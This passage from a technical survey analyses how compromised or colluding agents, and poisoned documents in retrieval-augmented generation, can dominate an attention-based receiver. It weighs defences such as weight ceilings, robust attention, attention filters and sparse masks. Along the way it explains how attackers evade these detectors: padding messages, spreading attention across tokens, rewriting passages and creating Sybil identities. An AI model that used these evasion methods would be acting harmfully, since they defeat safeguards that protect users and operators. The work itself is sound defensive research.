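These figures depend on the fixed length, which Hu and colleagues do not specify. With a length of 2, the dot product could reach 4 and the maximum weight would be 0.98. Even at length 1 the ceiling is loose, but a designer could lower it to about 0.3 by replacing the 1 in the denominator with a 6.

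The $2uV$ bound on influence applies to this sum, because a message's trust score at this stage doesn't depend on the other messages. One teammate can therefore shift the evidence about another teammate's message by at most $1.33V$. The effect on the verdict depends on the gain of the learned function that follows, and Herald doesn't limit that gain.

Hu and colleagues took the idea of normalizing keys from *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026). QUEST normalizes only the keys, to stop tokens with long keys from drawing attention away from the others. In one test, small networks had to find the one vector in a sequence that came from a different distribution and read the answer stored with it. In about half of the training examples, an easier cue also marked the answer. Many networks with ordinary attention learned only the easier cue, and in those runs the keys that carried it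 grew longer. Normalizing only the keys produced the correct solution in 58% of runs, while normalizing both queries and keys produced it in almost none.

Govindarajan and colleagues attribute the second result to the loss of the unusual vector's length, which helped to mark it. That can't be the whole explanation, since QUEST also discards the length of keys. But QUEST lets each query set how sharply it attends, which Herald has to prevent to have a ceiling. The result suggests that this restriction can make an unusual message harder to find.

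### Ordinary softmax in the policy

Herald's ceiling applies only to evidence about whether a message is authentic. Herald passes accepted messages on unchanged, and the policy's own attention has no ceiling. A message that barely reached the threshold counts as much in the policy's attention as one with a trust score of 0.99. In the earlier example, where a compromised sender scored 8 and an honest one 4, the compromised sender would still get 0.98 of the weight if Herald accepted every message.

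Hu and colleagues designed Herald to protect existing teams without retraining them. If every message arrives and Herald accepts them all, the team behaves exactly as before. Herald changes the policy's scores only for messages it has reconstructed because they were lost or rejected. It gives each reconstruction a confidence $c$ and adds $\ln c$ to its score, so a confidence of 0.5 halves that message's weight relative to the others.

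The fixed categories limit content to some extent. An attacker can send only a finite number of different messages, so the key and value vectors the policy computes from them have a maximum length. The trained matrices determine this maximum, which could be large.

A receiver could also apply trust scores within the policy's attention. *GLST* (2026), a defence for cars that share what their sensors detect, adjusts each car's attention weight according to a trust score. The score is a weighted sum of three separate measures of trust rather than their product, which would penalize an honest car too heavily whenever one measure was wrongly low.

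Scaling weights by trust protects less than a ceiling does. If the compromised sender with a score of 8 had a trust score of 0.2 and every other sender had 1, multiplying the weights by trust and rescaling them would still leave the compromised sender with 0.91 of the total weight.

### Herald under attack

Hu and colleagues tested Herald in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit and the team fights an army run by the game's AI. All the attack tests used the map *corridor*, with six agents and links that lost 90% of authentic messages. Without an attack, the team won 57.9% of 1,000 games when every message arrived. At 90% loss, it won 52.5% with Herald and 13.5% when the policy left out the lost messages.

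The researchers tried three kinds of manipulation:

- *Flip* changes 10, 20 or 30 of a message's 33 fields to other categories.
- *Replay* sends the sender's own message from 10, 20 or 30 steps earlier.
- *Grad* changes up to 10, 20 or 30 fields to the categories that should do most to change the receiver's action. The attacker has to know the receiver's internal state and the other messages it received.

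In one set of tests, each link delivered a false message in 10% to 90% of steps. A receiver with five teammates therefore got, on average, 0.5 authentic messages and 0.5 to 4.5 false ones per step. In another set, the attacker controlled one to six of the six agents.

Without the verifier, Grad did the most damage, and even its weakest version clearly lowered the win rate from the 52.5% baseline. Hu and colleagues report that the verifier restored performance under all three attacks, including at false-message rates of up to 90%, although they trained it only on rates up to 50%. They plot the win rates under attack but don't give exact figures.

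However, when Flip changed only 10 of a message's 33 fields, the team could win more often without the verifier than with it, and even more often than with no attack. The false messages always arrived, so their 23 correct fields supplied information that the poor links would otherwise have lost.

No experiment tests the limits on weight and content apart from the rest of the verifier. The attack tests only compare results with the whole verifier on and off. An ablation study removed parts of Herald one at a time, with a largest drop of 5.2 percentage points, but it involved no attacks and covered only the training and prediction of lost messages. Measuring the effect of the limits would require running the same attacks on a verifier with unrestricted keys and value vectors and no 1 in the denominator.

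The tests also favoured Herald in two ways. The researchers trained a separate verifier for each kind of manipulation, and Grad's changes were selected only for their effect on the receiver's action, not for a high trust score. An attack designed to achieve both would be a harder test.

### Turning messages into action preferences

In their active-defence framework from 2023, Yu and colleagues took a different approach to limiting content. The receiver converts each message, together with its own observation, into a preference vector with one number for each possible action. It then adds these vectors to the preferences $p_0$ that it has formed on its own:

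$$p = p_0 + r_1p_1 + \dots + r_np_n$$

Here $p_j$ is the preference vector from message $j$, and $r_j$ is the message's estimated reliability, between 0 and 1. Softmax then turns the total preferences into a probability for each action.

The reliabilities don't have to sum to one, so a compromised sender can't reduce a decisive sender's weight by raising its own. For the same reason, uninformed teammates with preferences near zero don't dilute the decisive sender's report.

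Messages also stay out of the receiver's memory, which the network updates only from the receiver's own observations. A false message can therefore directly affect only the current decision, but the receiver can't store an honest message for later. It also can't make full use of two messages that have to be read together, such as one with a vehicle's position and another with an instruction to approach or avoid it.

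The paper's Proposition 1 is about the action a message recommends most, meaning the one with the highest number in its preference vector. Including the message raises that action's probability, and a higher reliability raises it further. The action it recommends least becomes less likely in the same way. To derive this, let $b_k$ be the message's preference for action $k$, $c_k$ the total preference from everything else, $r$ the message's reliability and $m$ the action it recommends most. The probability of action $m$ is

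$$\frac{1}{\sum_k e^{c_k - c_m}\, e^{r(b_k - b_m)}}$$

No $b_k$ is larger than $b_m$, so a higher $r$ can only shrink the terms in the sum, which raises the probability.

This gives the direction of a message's effect but doesn't limit its size. Yu and colleagues don't bound the preferences, which come from a neural network, and they let the attacker change a message by any amount. Suppose the receiver prefers west to east by 1, and a false message with a reliability of 0.1 favours east. If the message favours east by 5, the receiver still prefers west by 0.5. If the message favours east by 30, the receiver prefers east by 2 and goes east with probability 0.88.

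A cap on the preferences would solve this problem. If every number in a message's preference vector lay between $-P$ and $P$, replacing one message could change the difference between two actions' totals by at most $4P$. A receiver whose top action led by more than $4P$ would keep the same top action. Retraining couldn't weaken this limit by making a later layer steeper, because no layer follows the sum. But retraining could still shrink the receiver's own preferences until a change of $4P$ was enough to change its top action.

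Yu and colleagues trained the reliability estimator on about 300,000 messages, including random and adversarial ones. They labelled a message reliable if its preference for the best action was higher than its average preference across all actions, so they could label an altered message reliable or an honest one unreliable.

They tested the framework on three tasks, each with five agents. In one of them, Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but needs a teammate to collect it. The four attacks ranged from random noise to messages optimized against the policy, and the estimator had not been trained on any of them. Overall, teams using active defence finished tasks faster than those using TarMAC, adversarial training (which exposes the team to attacks while it learns) or the majority method of Sun and colleagues.

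Unlike the Herald tests, this study measured the parts of the defence separately. Preference vectors alone added a little robustness in some cases, but the reliability estimator produced most of the improvement. A hypothetical estimator that always classified messages correctly did even better. Limiting messages to action preferences therefore seems to offer little protection by itself, at least when the preferences have no cap.

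### Attention as a robust average

Instead of estimating reliability with a trained classifier, a receiver can reduce the effect of value vectors that lie far from the rest. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, derive an attention layer of this kind from robust statistics. They start from the fact that the ordinary aggregate is the point $z$ that minimizes

$$\sum_j a_j\, \|v_j - z\|^2$$

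Because the formula squares each distance, a vector twice as far away has four times the penalty, so a distant vector pulls the solution strongly towards itself. Hou and colleagues use penalties that grow more slowly. Their method starts from the ordinary aggregate and measures the distance $r_j$ from each value vector to it. It then multiplies each weight by a factor $w_j$ that depends on this distance, and averages again:

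$$z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}$$

About three repetitions are enough. The table shows the factor for each penalty. A vector's pull, its factor times its distance, measures how strongly it draws the aggregate per unit of weight.

| Penalty | Factor at distance $r$ | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance (ordinary attention) | 1 | $r$, without limit |
| Distance | $1/r$ | 1 |
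| Huber | 1 up to distance $\delta$, then $\delta/r$ | at most $\delta$ |
| Minimax concave penalty (MCP) | $1/r - 1/\gamma$, or 0 beyond distance $\gamma$ | $1 - r/\gamma$, or 0 beyond distance $\gamma$ |

MCP removes a vector completely once its distance exceeds $\gamma$, which Hou and colleagues set to 4 by default. The next table applies MCP with that setting to a team of eight in which seven senders report 0. The eighth sender's weight is either 0.89, from a lead of 4 under softmax, or 0.30, from a ceiling.

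| Eighth sender's report | Its weight | Ordinary aggregate | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 8.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

MCP removes the report of 10 after one step if its weight is 0.30. If its weight is 0.89, the report pulls the starting aggregate up to 8.9, so the seven reports of 0 are far from it and MCP removes them instead. Reweighting by content therefore doesn't replace a limit on weight.

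For the penalty that uses plain distance, the minimizing point is known as the geometric median. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use a classical guarantee for it. Suppose compromised senders hold a total weight of $\theta$, which is less than one half, and all the honest vectors lie within a distance $R$ of some point. The geometric median then lies within

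$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}\,R$$

of the same point, however far away the compromised vectors are. At $\theta = 0.3$ this distance is $3.5R$, and at $\theta = 0.45$ it is $11R$. When the honest senders agree exactly, $R$ is 0 and one compromised sender under a ceiling of 0.3 can't move the geometric median at all. It could still move an ordinary weighted average by up to $0.6V$.

MCP needs a limit on length as well. If the eighth sender has a weight of 0.3 and reports a number above about 13.3, the starting aggregate is more than 4 away from every report. All the factors are then 0, so the formula divides zero by zero.

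### Honest outliers

The calculation uses only weights and distances, so it treats an honest report and a false one with the same content identically. If the eighth sender has found the target and reports 1, a ceiling of 0.3 reduces the aggregate to 0.30, and three rounds of MCP reduce it to 0.02. Without the ceiling, the same procedure would raise the aggregate to 1.00. The ceiling prevents a compromised sender from outweighing the honest majority, but it also makes a decisive sender an outlier.

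The Huber penalty can avoid this loss because it leaves nearby vectors unchanged. With $\delta = 1$, every report in the example is within the limit and the aggregate stays at 0.30. A designer could set $\delta$ just above the distances among honest messages, so the layer reduces only vectors beyond that range. However, a false report within the range would keep its full effect.

The benchmark results show a similar trade-off. Hou and colleagues added their layer to the language model BERT without retraining it and measured how well it sorted news articles by topic. They attacked the model with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms.

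| Layer | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 94.2% | 19.7% |
| Huber | 94.2% | 24.2% |
| MCP | 93.2% | 39.2% |

MCP provided much more protection and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by one percentage point. For an image classifier under a moderate attack, the robust layer raised accuracy from 1.8% to 48.1% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.3 points.

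Their graph experiments are closer to a team of agents, because each node in a network of scientific papers combines vectors from its neighbours. Under the strongest attack on the links between papers, the design raised accuracy from 56.7% to 66.5%. In all of these tests, average accuracy would barely change if a rare message that only one sender could provide were lost.

An earlier design lowers the weight of unusual messages even more directly. *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) treats attention as an estimate of how densely key and value vectors fill different regions. It lowers the weight of entries in sparse regions, including entries with a typical key but unusual content. A decisive sender's report can easily be such an entry, because no other teammate has seen the same thing.

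Han and colleagues also offer a faster version, which draws several random subsets of the entries and computes each subset's average match with the query. It then applies attention only within the subset whose average match is the median. This excludes a compromised sender whose key matches the query far better than the others, as long as that sender appears in fewer than half of the subsets. It also excludes a decisive sender whose key matches equally well, under the same condition.

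A receiver can also compare messages with its own state, so that an honest sender doesn't have to agree with the majority. In Racioppo (2025), in *Robust Filter Attention*, each token's weight depends on the distance $d$ between the query and a prediction made from that token's key. Apart from a factor for how uncertain each prediction is, the weight before normalization is proportional to

$$\left(1 + \frac{d^2}{\nu}\right)^{-\kappa}$$

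where $\nu$ and $\kappa$ control how quickly it falls. It can't exceed 1, and making a key ever longer eventually increases the distance and lowers the weight.

An attacker whose prediction matches the query exactly can still receive most of the total weight after normalization. If seven honest messages have unnormalized weights of 0.01 each, the matching message gets 0.93 of the total. A sender with decisive news that contradicts the receiver's current state would get very little weight. Racioppo tested the layer on language modelling and long texts, where it matched or improved on a standard method, but did not report tests against attacks.

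## Measuring a sender's share when a message has many tokens

In the designs so far, each message is a single entry in the receiver's average, with one key and one value vector. When the agents are language models, a message is text, and the receiver gives each token its own weight. It computes these weights separately in each attention head, one of several parallel attention calculations within each layer, and recomputes them for every token it writes.

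A sender's share is then a sum over its tokens. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define it for one head as

$$A_k = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t \in Y}\ \sum_{i \in k} a_{t,i}$$

where $a_{t,i}$ is the weight of token $i$ in sender $k$'s message when the model produces token $t$ of its response, and $|Y|$ is the number of tokens in the response.

Constrained softmax can cap the inner sum at $u$. If the total weight on a sender's tokens exceeds $u$, the receiver scales those weights down by the same factor and shares the rest among the other tokens. The receiver's own instructions can serve as the null option. For a single head, the $2uV$ bound then holds for the whole message, as long as the query and the other senders' keys and value vectors stay the same.

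A ceiling on the average over heads would be much weaker than a ceiling on each head. If a model has 1,000 heads and a sender gets all the weight in ten of them and 0.05 in the rest, its average share is only about 0.06. Averaging over the tokens of a response can also hide a high share at the one token that matters, such as a number.

### Length and repetition

Longer messages get more weight. If the tokens of eight messages all have the same score and one message is ten times as long as each of the others, the long message's share is 10/17, or 0.59. Making a message $m$ times as long has the same effect as adding $\ln m$ to the score of each of its tokens, so a tenfold increase in length is equivalent to a score lead of 2.3. Honest senders who write long reports get the same advantage.

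A ceiling on each token's attention weight doesn't limit a sender's total share. Suppose a receiver reads 1,000 tokens, of which 999 score 0 and one, from a compromised sender, scores 4. That token's weight is 0.052, which is under a per-token ceiling of 0.06. If the sender replaces nine other tokens with copies of it, the weight of each copy falls to 0.036, but the ten copies together have a weight of 0.36.

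Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *AttnTrace* that the more similar the keys in a group of tokens, the lower the upper bound on the largest weight in the group. If $m$ tokens have identical keys, none can have a weight above $1/m$. As they replaced more honest texts with false ones that supported the same wrong answer, the largest weight on any token in the false texts fell steadily. A sender can likewise split its text into several messages, so the ceiling has to cover all of a sender's messages together.

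Methods for detecting attacks often correct for length, either by dividing a message's total attention weight by its number of tokens or by counting only its most attended tokens. A sender can evade both corrections. If it pads a ten-token message with 90 tokens that attract no attention, the average weight per token falls to a tenth while the total stays the same. If it spreads a weight of 0.5 evenly over 100 tokens, the top five hold only 0.025. A ceiling should therefore apply to the sum of the weights on all the message's tokens.

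### Filtering documents by attention

The best measurements of competing sources come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using several documents found by a search. Each document corresponds to a sender, and an attacker who plants a false document controls one sender.

In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) gave models ten passages per question, one of them false. To calculate each passage's normalized passage score, they averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads, then added up the weights on the passage's five or ten most attended tokens, or on all of its tokens. They expressed this sum as a percentage of the total for the ten passages.

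Honest passages had similar scores, while false ones usually stood out. One question asked how many of six planned towers of the Sagrada Família were complete. The correct answer was 5, and the false passage gave 3. Single tokens in that passage, such as "3", received more attention than many entire honest passages.

The researchers' filter removes the highest-scoring passage if the variance of the ten percentages is above 26.2, then recalculates the scores. It stops once the variance is low enough or it has removed as many passages as the defender expects to be false (one in these tests). If nine passages have equal scores, the filter removes the tenth if its score is above about 25%.

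The table shows results, in percent, for RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events. The false passage contained an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, and the score counted all tokens. Each cell gives the result without the filter, then with it.

| Model | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 72.0 → 64.0 | 52.2 → 65.0 | 26.6 → 2.4 |
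| Llama 2 | 61.0 → 56.0 | 5.8 → 60.2 | 88.2 → 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 71.0 → 67.0 | 48.4 → 68.2 | 14.0 → 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 56.0 → 57.0 | 24.3 → 50.3 | 49.6 → 10.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 63.0 | 52.4 → 61.2 | 33.4 → 7.0 |

GPT-4o's attention weights are not public, so the filter used Mistral-7B's weights instead. All of these models are now old, and most are small.

The filter can do more harm than good when an attack rarely works. In the PoisonedRAG attack, a language model writes a false passage supporting a wrong answer. On the Natural Questions dataset, Llama 2 gave the attacker's answer only 5.8% of the time under this attack. The filter reduced this to 3.6% but also lowered the share of correct answers from 56.8% to 51.8%.

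Length seems to explain part of what the score detects. In another test, the researchers compared the variance of the scores in two sets of passages to tell which set contained a false one. Guessing would be right half of the time. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the results were:

| Type of passage | Average length | Success counting top five tokens | Success counting all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
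| Honest | 191 characters | – | – |
| False instruction | 150 characters | 79% | 48% |
| PoisonedRAG | 369 characters | 54% | 79% |

Counting all tokens worked well against the long false passages and no better than guessing against the short ones.

Choudhary and colleagues also attacked their own filter. They repeatedly rewrote the false passage to make the wrong answer more likely while keeping the variance of the scores low. The attacks, tested on 20 questions per dataset, succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most. The attacks required access to the model and the exact honest passages, and took up to five hours per question. But they show that a passage can determine an answer without an unusually high average share. A ceiling of 25% on the same average would probably not have stopped them, although a ceiling in each head might have.

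In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) detect attacks by looking for attention collapse, where attention concentrates on a few documents. They divide each document's total attention weight by its length, rescale the results to sum to one, and compute their entropy, which is highest when all shares are equal. Five equal shares give an entropy of 1.61. If two false documents have shares of 0.4 each and the other three split the rest equally, the entropy falls to 1.27.

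Their detector, D-SCAN, combines this entropy with other measures of attention in a simple linear classifier. In the tests, PoisonedRAG generated two of the five documents in each attacked case. D-SCAN rated a random attacked case as more suspicious than a random clean one 93%, 83% and 91% of the time on three sets of questions. Leaving out the document-level measures reduced these figures to 81%, 80% and 86%.

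Low entropy doesn't prove an attack. If an honest document has a share of 0.8 because it alone contains the answer, and four others have 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.78, lower than in the attack example. D-SCAN only raises an alarm, so someone still has to decide what to do with the suspicious documents. The filter of Choudhary and colleagues removes a document entirely. Neither method keeps a document but reduces its share.

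### When one message absorbs another

A sender's content can also end up in tokens outside its own messages. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, including those in other messages, to each token's vector.

Suppose a model has two layers, each with a ceiling of 0.3 on a sender's attention weight. In the first layer, every honest message takes 30% of its content from a compromised sender. In the second, the receiver gives the compromised sender a weight of 0.3 and the honest messages a combined 0.7. The compromised sender then accounts for $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$ of what the receiver reads. This example ignores the copy of its own vector that each token keeps, which would reduce the effect. A sender's share can also exceed the ceiling when teammates relay each other's messages over several rounds.

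*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) presents SDAG, a method that stops tokens in one document from attending to tokens in another. SDAG does this by changing the attention mask, which determines which tokens each token can attend to, and it needs no retraining. Tokens in the question and the answer can still attend to every document.

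The table shows results in percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five documents, one of them false. Each cell gives the result with ordinary attention, then with SDAG.

| Question set | Attack succeeds | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68 → 41 | 15 → 23 |
| TriviaQA | 47 → 20 | 54 → 69 |
| Natural Questions | 41 → 17 | 33 → 37 |

With ten documents, still only one of them false, SDAG reduced attack success to 28%, 11% and 10%. It also worked against attackers who rewrote the false document after seeing the honest documents or the system's earlier answer. On Natural Questions, these attacks succeeded about 18% and 17% of the time, compared with 44% and 40% under ordinary attention. Neither attacker optimized the text against the mask.

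The reason SDAG works is less clear. Dekel and colleagues argue that false documents corrupt the model's representation of honest ones. To test this, they saved the internal vectors of honest documents with and without the mask, then had the model answer from one saved document at a time. The average probability of the correct answer's first token was 0.060 with the mask and 0.049 without it. But they didn't run the test without a false document, so the lower probability without the mask may instead come from honest documents interfering with one another.

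The order of the documents gives another reason for doubt. A token in these models can attend only to earlier tokens, so a false document in last place can't affect the honest ones before it. Yet SDAG reduced attack success from 45% to 27% when the false document came last, and from 42% to 28% when it came first. Much of the benefit must therefore have another cause. A false document may be more persuasive when its tokens can attend to the honest ones.

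SDAG made the models somewhat less accurate without an attack. On questions that required combining several documents, accuracy fell from 78% to 71% for Llama, 78% to 75% for Qwen and 79% to 73% for Mistral. After brief training with the mask, accuracy rose to 92%, 79% and 80%, respectively, although the models with ordinary attention had no equivalent training.

SDAG doesn't limit a document's share, because the question and answer tokens can still give one document all their attention weight. But it would make a ceiling on a sender's share more meaningful by keeping each sender's content within that sender's tokens until the receiver reads them.

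After that, the content can still spread through the receiver's own writing. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the tokens a model has already generated. For example, suppose 10% of the influence on the final answer comes directly from a message and 60% comes from the model's earlier notes, and 80% of the influence on those notes came from the same message. The message's total influence is then $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58$, nearly six times its direct share.

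### Whether a larger share means more influence

Choudhary and colleagues say they use attention as a proxy that takes little compute, not as a causal measure. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) measures causal effect by deleting one document and recording how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same answer. This takes only one pass through the model per document, because the model doesn't have to write a new answer.

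Cohen-Wang and colleagues used removals to test how well attention predicts influence. Averaging the attention weights over all heads predicted influence poorly for the model Phi-3.5-mini. They then learned how much to rely on each head, using 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each. The resulting method, AT2, predicted the effects of removals about as well as methods that repeat many removals for every new answer.

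Attention heads differ greatly in what they attend to. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was asked about the shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head focused on 27, 21 and 25, the three distances in the model's answer, while two others focused on text that seemed unrelated. Averaging attention across heads gives all three equal weight.

When several sources agree, as in the earlier example of eight teammates who all report 1, removal tests can mislead and attention can be more informative. Wang and colleagues gave a model 50 texts, including five false ones that supported the same wrong answer, and used each method to pick the five most influential. On HotpotQA, 75% of the texts picked by average attention were false, compared with 27% of those picked by removing one text at a time.

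Their own method, AttnTrace, reached 95%. It averages the weights of each text's five most attended tokens over 30 random subsets of the texts, so that attention is split between similar texts less often. In a test on Natural Questions with three false texts, removing the five texts that AttnTrace chose reduced attack success from 49% to 4%, so those texts had largely caused the wrong answers. AttnTrace finds the source of an attack afterwards but doesn't limit any text's share of attention beforehand.

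Other results show that attention and influence can separate:

- In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), the type of inserted message that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behavior. The comparison covered only 36 matched cases and one layer.
- *Warranted Attention* (2026) changed how much different passages contributed to a ranking while the attention share of the supporting passages stayed almost the same. The effects on the ranking were very small.
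- D-SCAN often detected false documents even when the model didn't give the attacker's answer, so they had attracted attention without changing the result.
- *AgentWatcher* (2026), which uses attention to find the text behind an agent's action, notes that parts of a malicious instruction may have low weights.

The $2uV$ bound applies within each head, so a ceiling doesn't require attention to predict influence accurately. A low average over many heads doesn't guarantee that bound.

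### Agents that share internal states

Some teams of language models exchange internal states as well as text. They usually share the KV cache, which stores the key and value vectors of all the tokens a model has read or written. A receiver can attend to another agent's cache directly, as if it had read the text itself.

In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied a team in which each specialist holds part of the evidence and sends its cache to a coordinator, which answers the question. On 65 questions, the team gave exactly the right answer 34% of the time with caches and 23% with text alone, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. Removing an essential specialist made 10 of 21 correct answers wrong.

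Replacing a specialist's cache with random numbers or multiplying its vectors by eight reduced performance to nearly zero. A filter that rejected caches of unusual size stopped both attacks. But an attacker who knew the model and kept the vectors at their normal size avoided detection and reduced exact answers from 32% to 8%. Limiting vector length was therefore not enough when the coordinator could give one specialist any amount of weight.

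Brito and Baquero's most successful defence attaches a cryptographic code to each cache. The coordinator accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The code detects only changes made in transit, so a compromised specialist can still sign a false cache. Another system, *LCGuard* (2026), transforms caches before agents share them to make private information harder to recover.

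None of these defences caps how much of the coordinator's attention one agent can receive, and such a cap appears to be untested. It would suit this kind of team well because the specialists prepare their caches in parallel, so one specialist's text can't affect another's cache, and each token can be traced to its specialist. The coordinator could add up each specialist's weights in every head and apply constrained softmax to the totals. A compromised specialist could still affect the coordinator's own vectors in one layer and, through them, its queries in the next, so a cap in each head would not by itself guarantee a limit on that specialist's influence over the final answer.

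## Several compromised senders and repeated rounds

The guarantees so far cover one compromised sender and one round of averaging. Influence adds up when several compromised senders work together, and when agents repeatedly average one another's messages before acting.

### Colluding senders

With a ceiling of $u$ on each sender's weight, $k$ colluding senders can hold up to $ku$ of the total, or all of it once $ku$ reaches 1. At $u = 0.3$, two of them can hold 0.6. Replacing one message moves the aggregate by at most $2uV$, so replacing $k$ messages one after another moves it by at most $2kuV$, and never by more than $2V$.

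In the earlier case with a ceiling of 0.3, a compromised sender with a score of 8 could cancel the report of a decisive sender with a score of 4, but not reverse it. Suppose one of the six uninformed teammates is also compromised, scores 8 and reports −1. Constrained softmax then gives a weight of 0.3 to each compromised sender, 0.3 to the decisive sender and 0.02 to each of the other five teammates. The aggregate is −0.3, so the two compromised senders together reverse the decisive sender's report.

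To keep $k$ colluding senders below half of the weight, the ceiling on each sender's weight must be below $1/(2k)$, which is 0.25 for two senders and 0.167 for three. If four of eight senders collude, even equal weights give them half, so keeping them below half also requires a null option.

Raising the temperature reduces the combined weight of a group of teammates, whether they are informed or colluding, so it limits colluding groups better than a hard ceiling does. With eight senders, scores between −5 and 5, and $T = 9.1$, $k$ colluding senders with the highest score hold $3k/(8 + 2k)$ of the total weight if the others all have the lowest.

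| Colluding senders out of eight | Hard ceiling of 0.3 | $T = 9.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The difference arises because temperature also guarantees each honest sender a minimum weight, while a hard ceiling lets the attackers push honest senders' weights towards zero.

Agents that read text may also be persuaded by agreement itself. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of five language-model agents, two of them malicious, on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. In one attack, the two malicious agents independently stated false facts with confidence. In another, they endorsed each other's claims and challenged anyone who disagreed. The table shows how often, in percent, each attack led the team to a wrong answer.

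| Model | Independent attackers | Mutual endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.6 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4 | 53.6 |

Both columns had the same number of attackers, although their instructions differed in more than the endorsements. In a weighted sum with fixed weights, two false reports have the same effect whether or not the senders endorse each other. A ceiling therefore doesn't address any extra influence that apparent agreement has on a language model.

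### False identities

An attacker that can create fake teammates may not need to compromise several real ones. Douceur (2002) named this strategy in *The Sybil Attack* and showed how it defeats systems that rely on redundancy, because one hostile participant can present many identities and control a large part of the system.

If each sender's weight is capped at 0.3, four identities can together hold all of the weight. Lowering the cap only raises the number needed. Even under plain averaging, seven false identities alongside seven honest senders hold half of the weight, and 63 would hold 90%.

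Douceur showed that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. In a team of drones with a fixed roster, the operator can act as that authority by issuing one cryptographic key per drone and rejecting all other senders. An open network of software agents may not have a central authority.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. A count of agents can therefore be a very poor estimate of the number of independent sources. The ratio doesn't measure fraud, since one person may have good reasons to run many agents.

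Giving newcomers a small weight helps only if attackers can't create many identities. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, limits the influence an attacker gains from $m$ new identities to roughly $m$ times the starting weight. But according to the paper, programs can create thousands of agents at almost no cost, so their combined influence can still exceed that of established members. Thirty newcomers with a weight of 0.01 each would match one sender at a ceiling of 0.3.

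### A limit on a group's total weight

A receiver that knows which senders the same attacker could control can limit their combined weight. For a group $G$ with a limit of $U$, the rule is

$$\sum_{j \in G} a_j \le U$$

The receiver can enforce this with constrained softmax on the group totals, just as it can cap a message's total over many tokens. The group then counts as a single sender, so it can move the aggregate by at most $2UV$, however many identities it contains.

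If the two compromised senders in the example share a limit of 0.3, each gets a weight of 0.15. The honest report still has a weight of 0.3, so the aggregate returns to 0.

To apply the rule, the receiver must know who controls whom. Checking each sender's credentials separately isn't enough, because every agent in a swarm can have a valid identity, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a person or company with a verified legal identity. A receiver could then group agents by owner, and adding another owner would take the attacker some effort or money. This would not help against an attacker who breaks into agents with different owners.

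Ownership may also be the wrong basis for grouping. Eight drones from different operators might run the same software and have the same flaw. But putting them all in one group with a limit of 0.3 would leave 0.7 for the null option, and the receiver would lose most of the benefit of having teammates.

Without ownership records, the receiver has to infer groups from behaviour. GroupGuard labels messages as supporting or questioning other agents and looks for tight clusters of mutual support. It then gives the suspects test questions meant to expose malicious agents, and cuts off those that fail. Its average detection accuracy ranged from 71% to 88%, depending on the model and the attack. On DeepSeek-V3.1, removing the test questions lowered accuracy against mutual endorsement from 83% to 63%. Attackers can avoid forming such clusters by not endorsing each other in public. Honest agents may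 also form a cluster if they observed the same thing.

If a designer knows how many senders might collude but not which ones, they can cap the combined weight of every group of that size. Suppose no two of eight senders should together receive more than 0.4 of the total attention weight. Capping each sender at 0.2 achieves this, but it also limits a sender whose message is decisive to 0.2. Capping each pair's combined weight at 0.4 instead allows one sender to receive 0.3 if the other seven receive 0.1 each.

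With a pair limit, however, a compromised sender can take the weight of 0.3 first, which reduces a decisive sender's weight to 0.1. The aggregate is then −0.2, whereas the two reports would have cancelled under separate ceilings of 0.2. A pair limit can also raise a third sender's weight when one sender's score rises, so the derivation of the $2uV$ bound no longer applies.

### Repeated averaging

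A group limit can't cover an honest teammate that an attacker has persuaded. Such teammates matter when agents exchange messages over several rounds, because each agent's next message contains some of what it just received.

Suppose all honest agents hold the same value $x_t$ after $t$ rounds, and one compromised sender sends $c$ every time. If each honest agent gives that sender a weight of $u$ and divides the rest among the honest agents, including itself, then

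$$x_{t+1} = uc + (1-u)x_t$$

Each round multiplies the share of the original value by $1-u$, so after $t$ rounds the compromised sender's share is

$$1 - (1-u)^t$$

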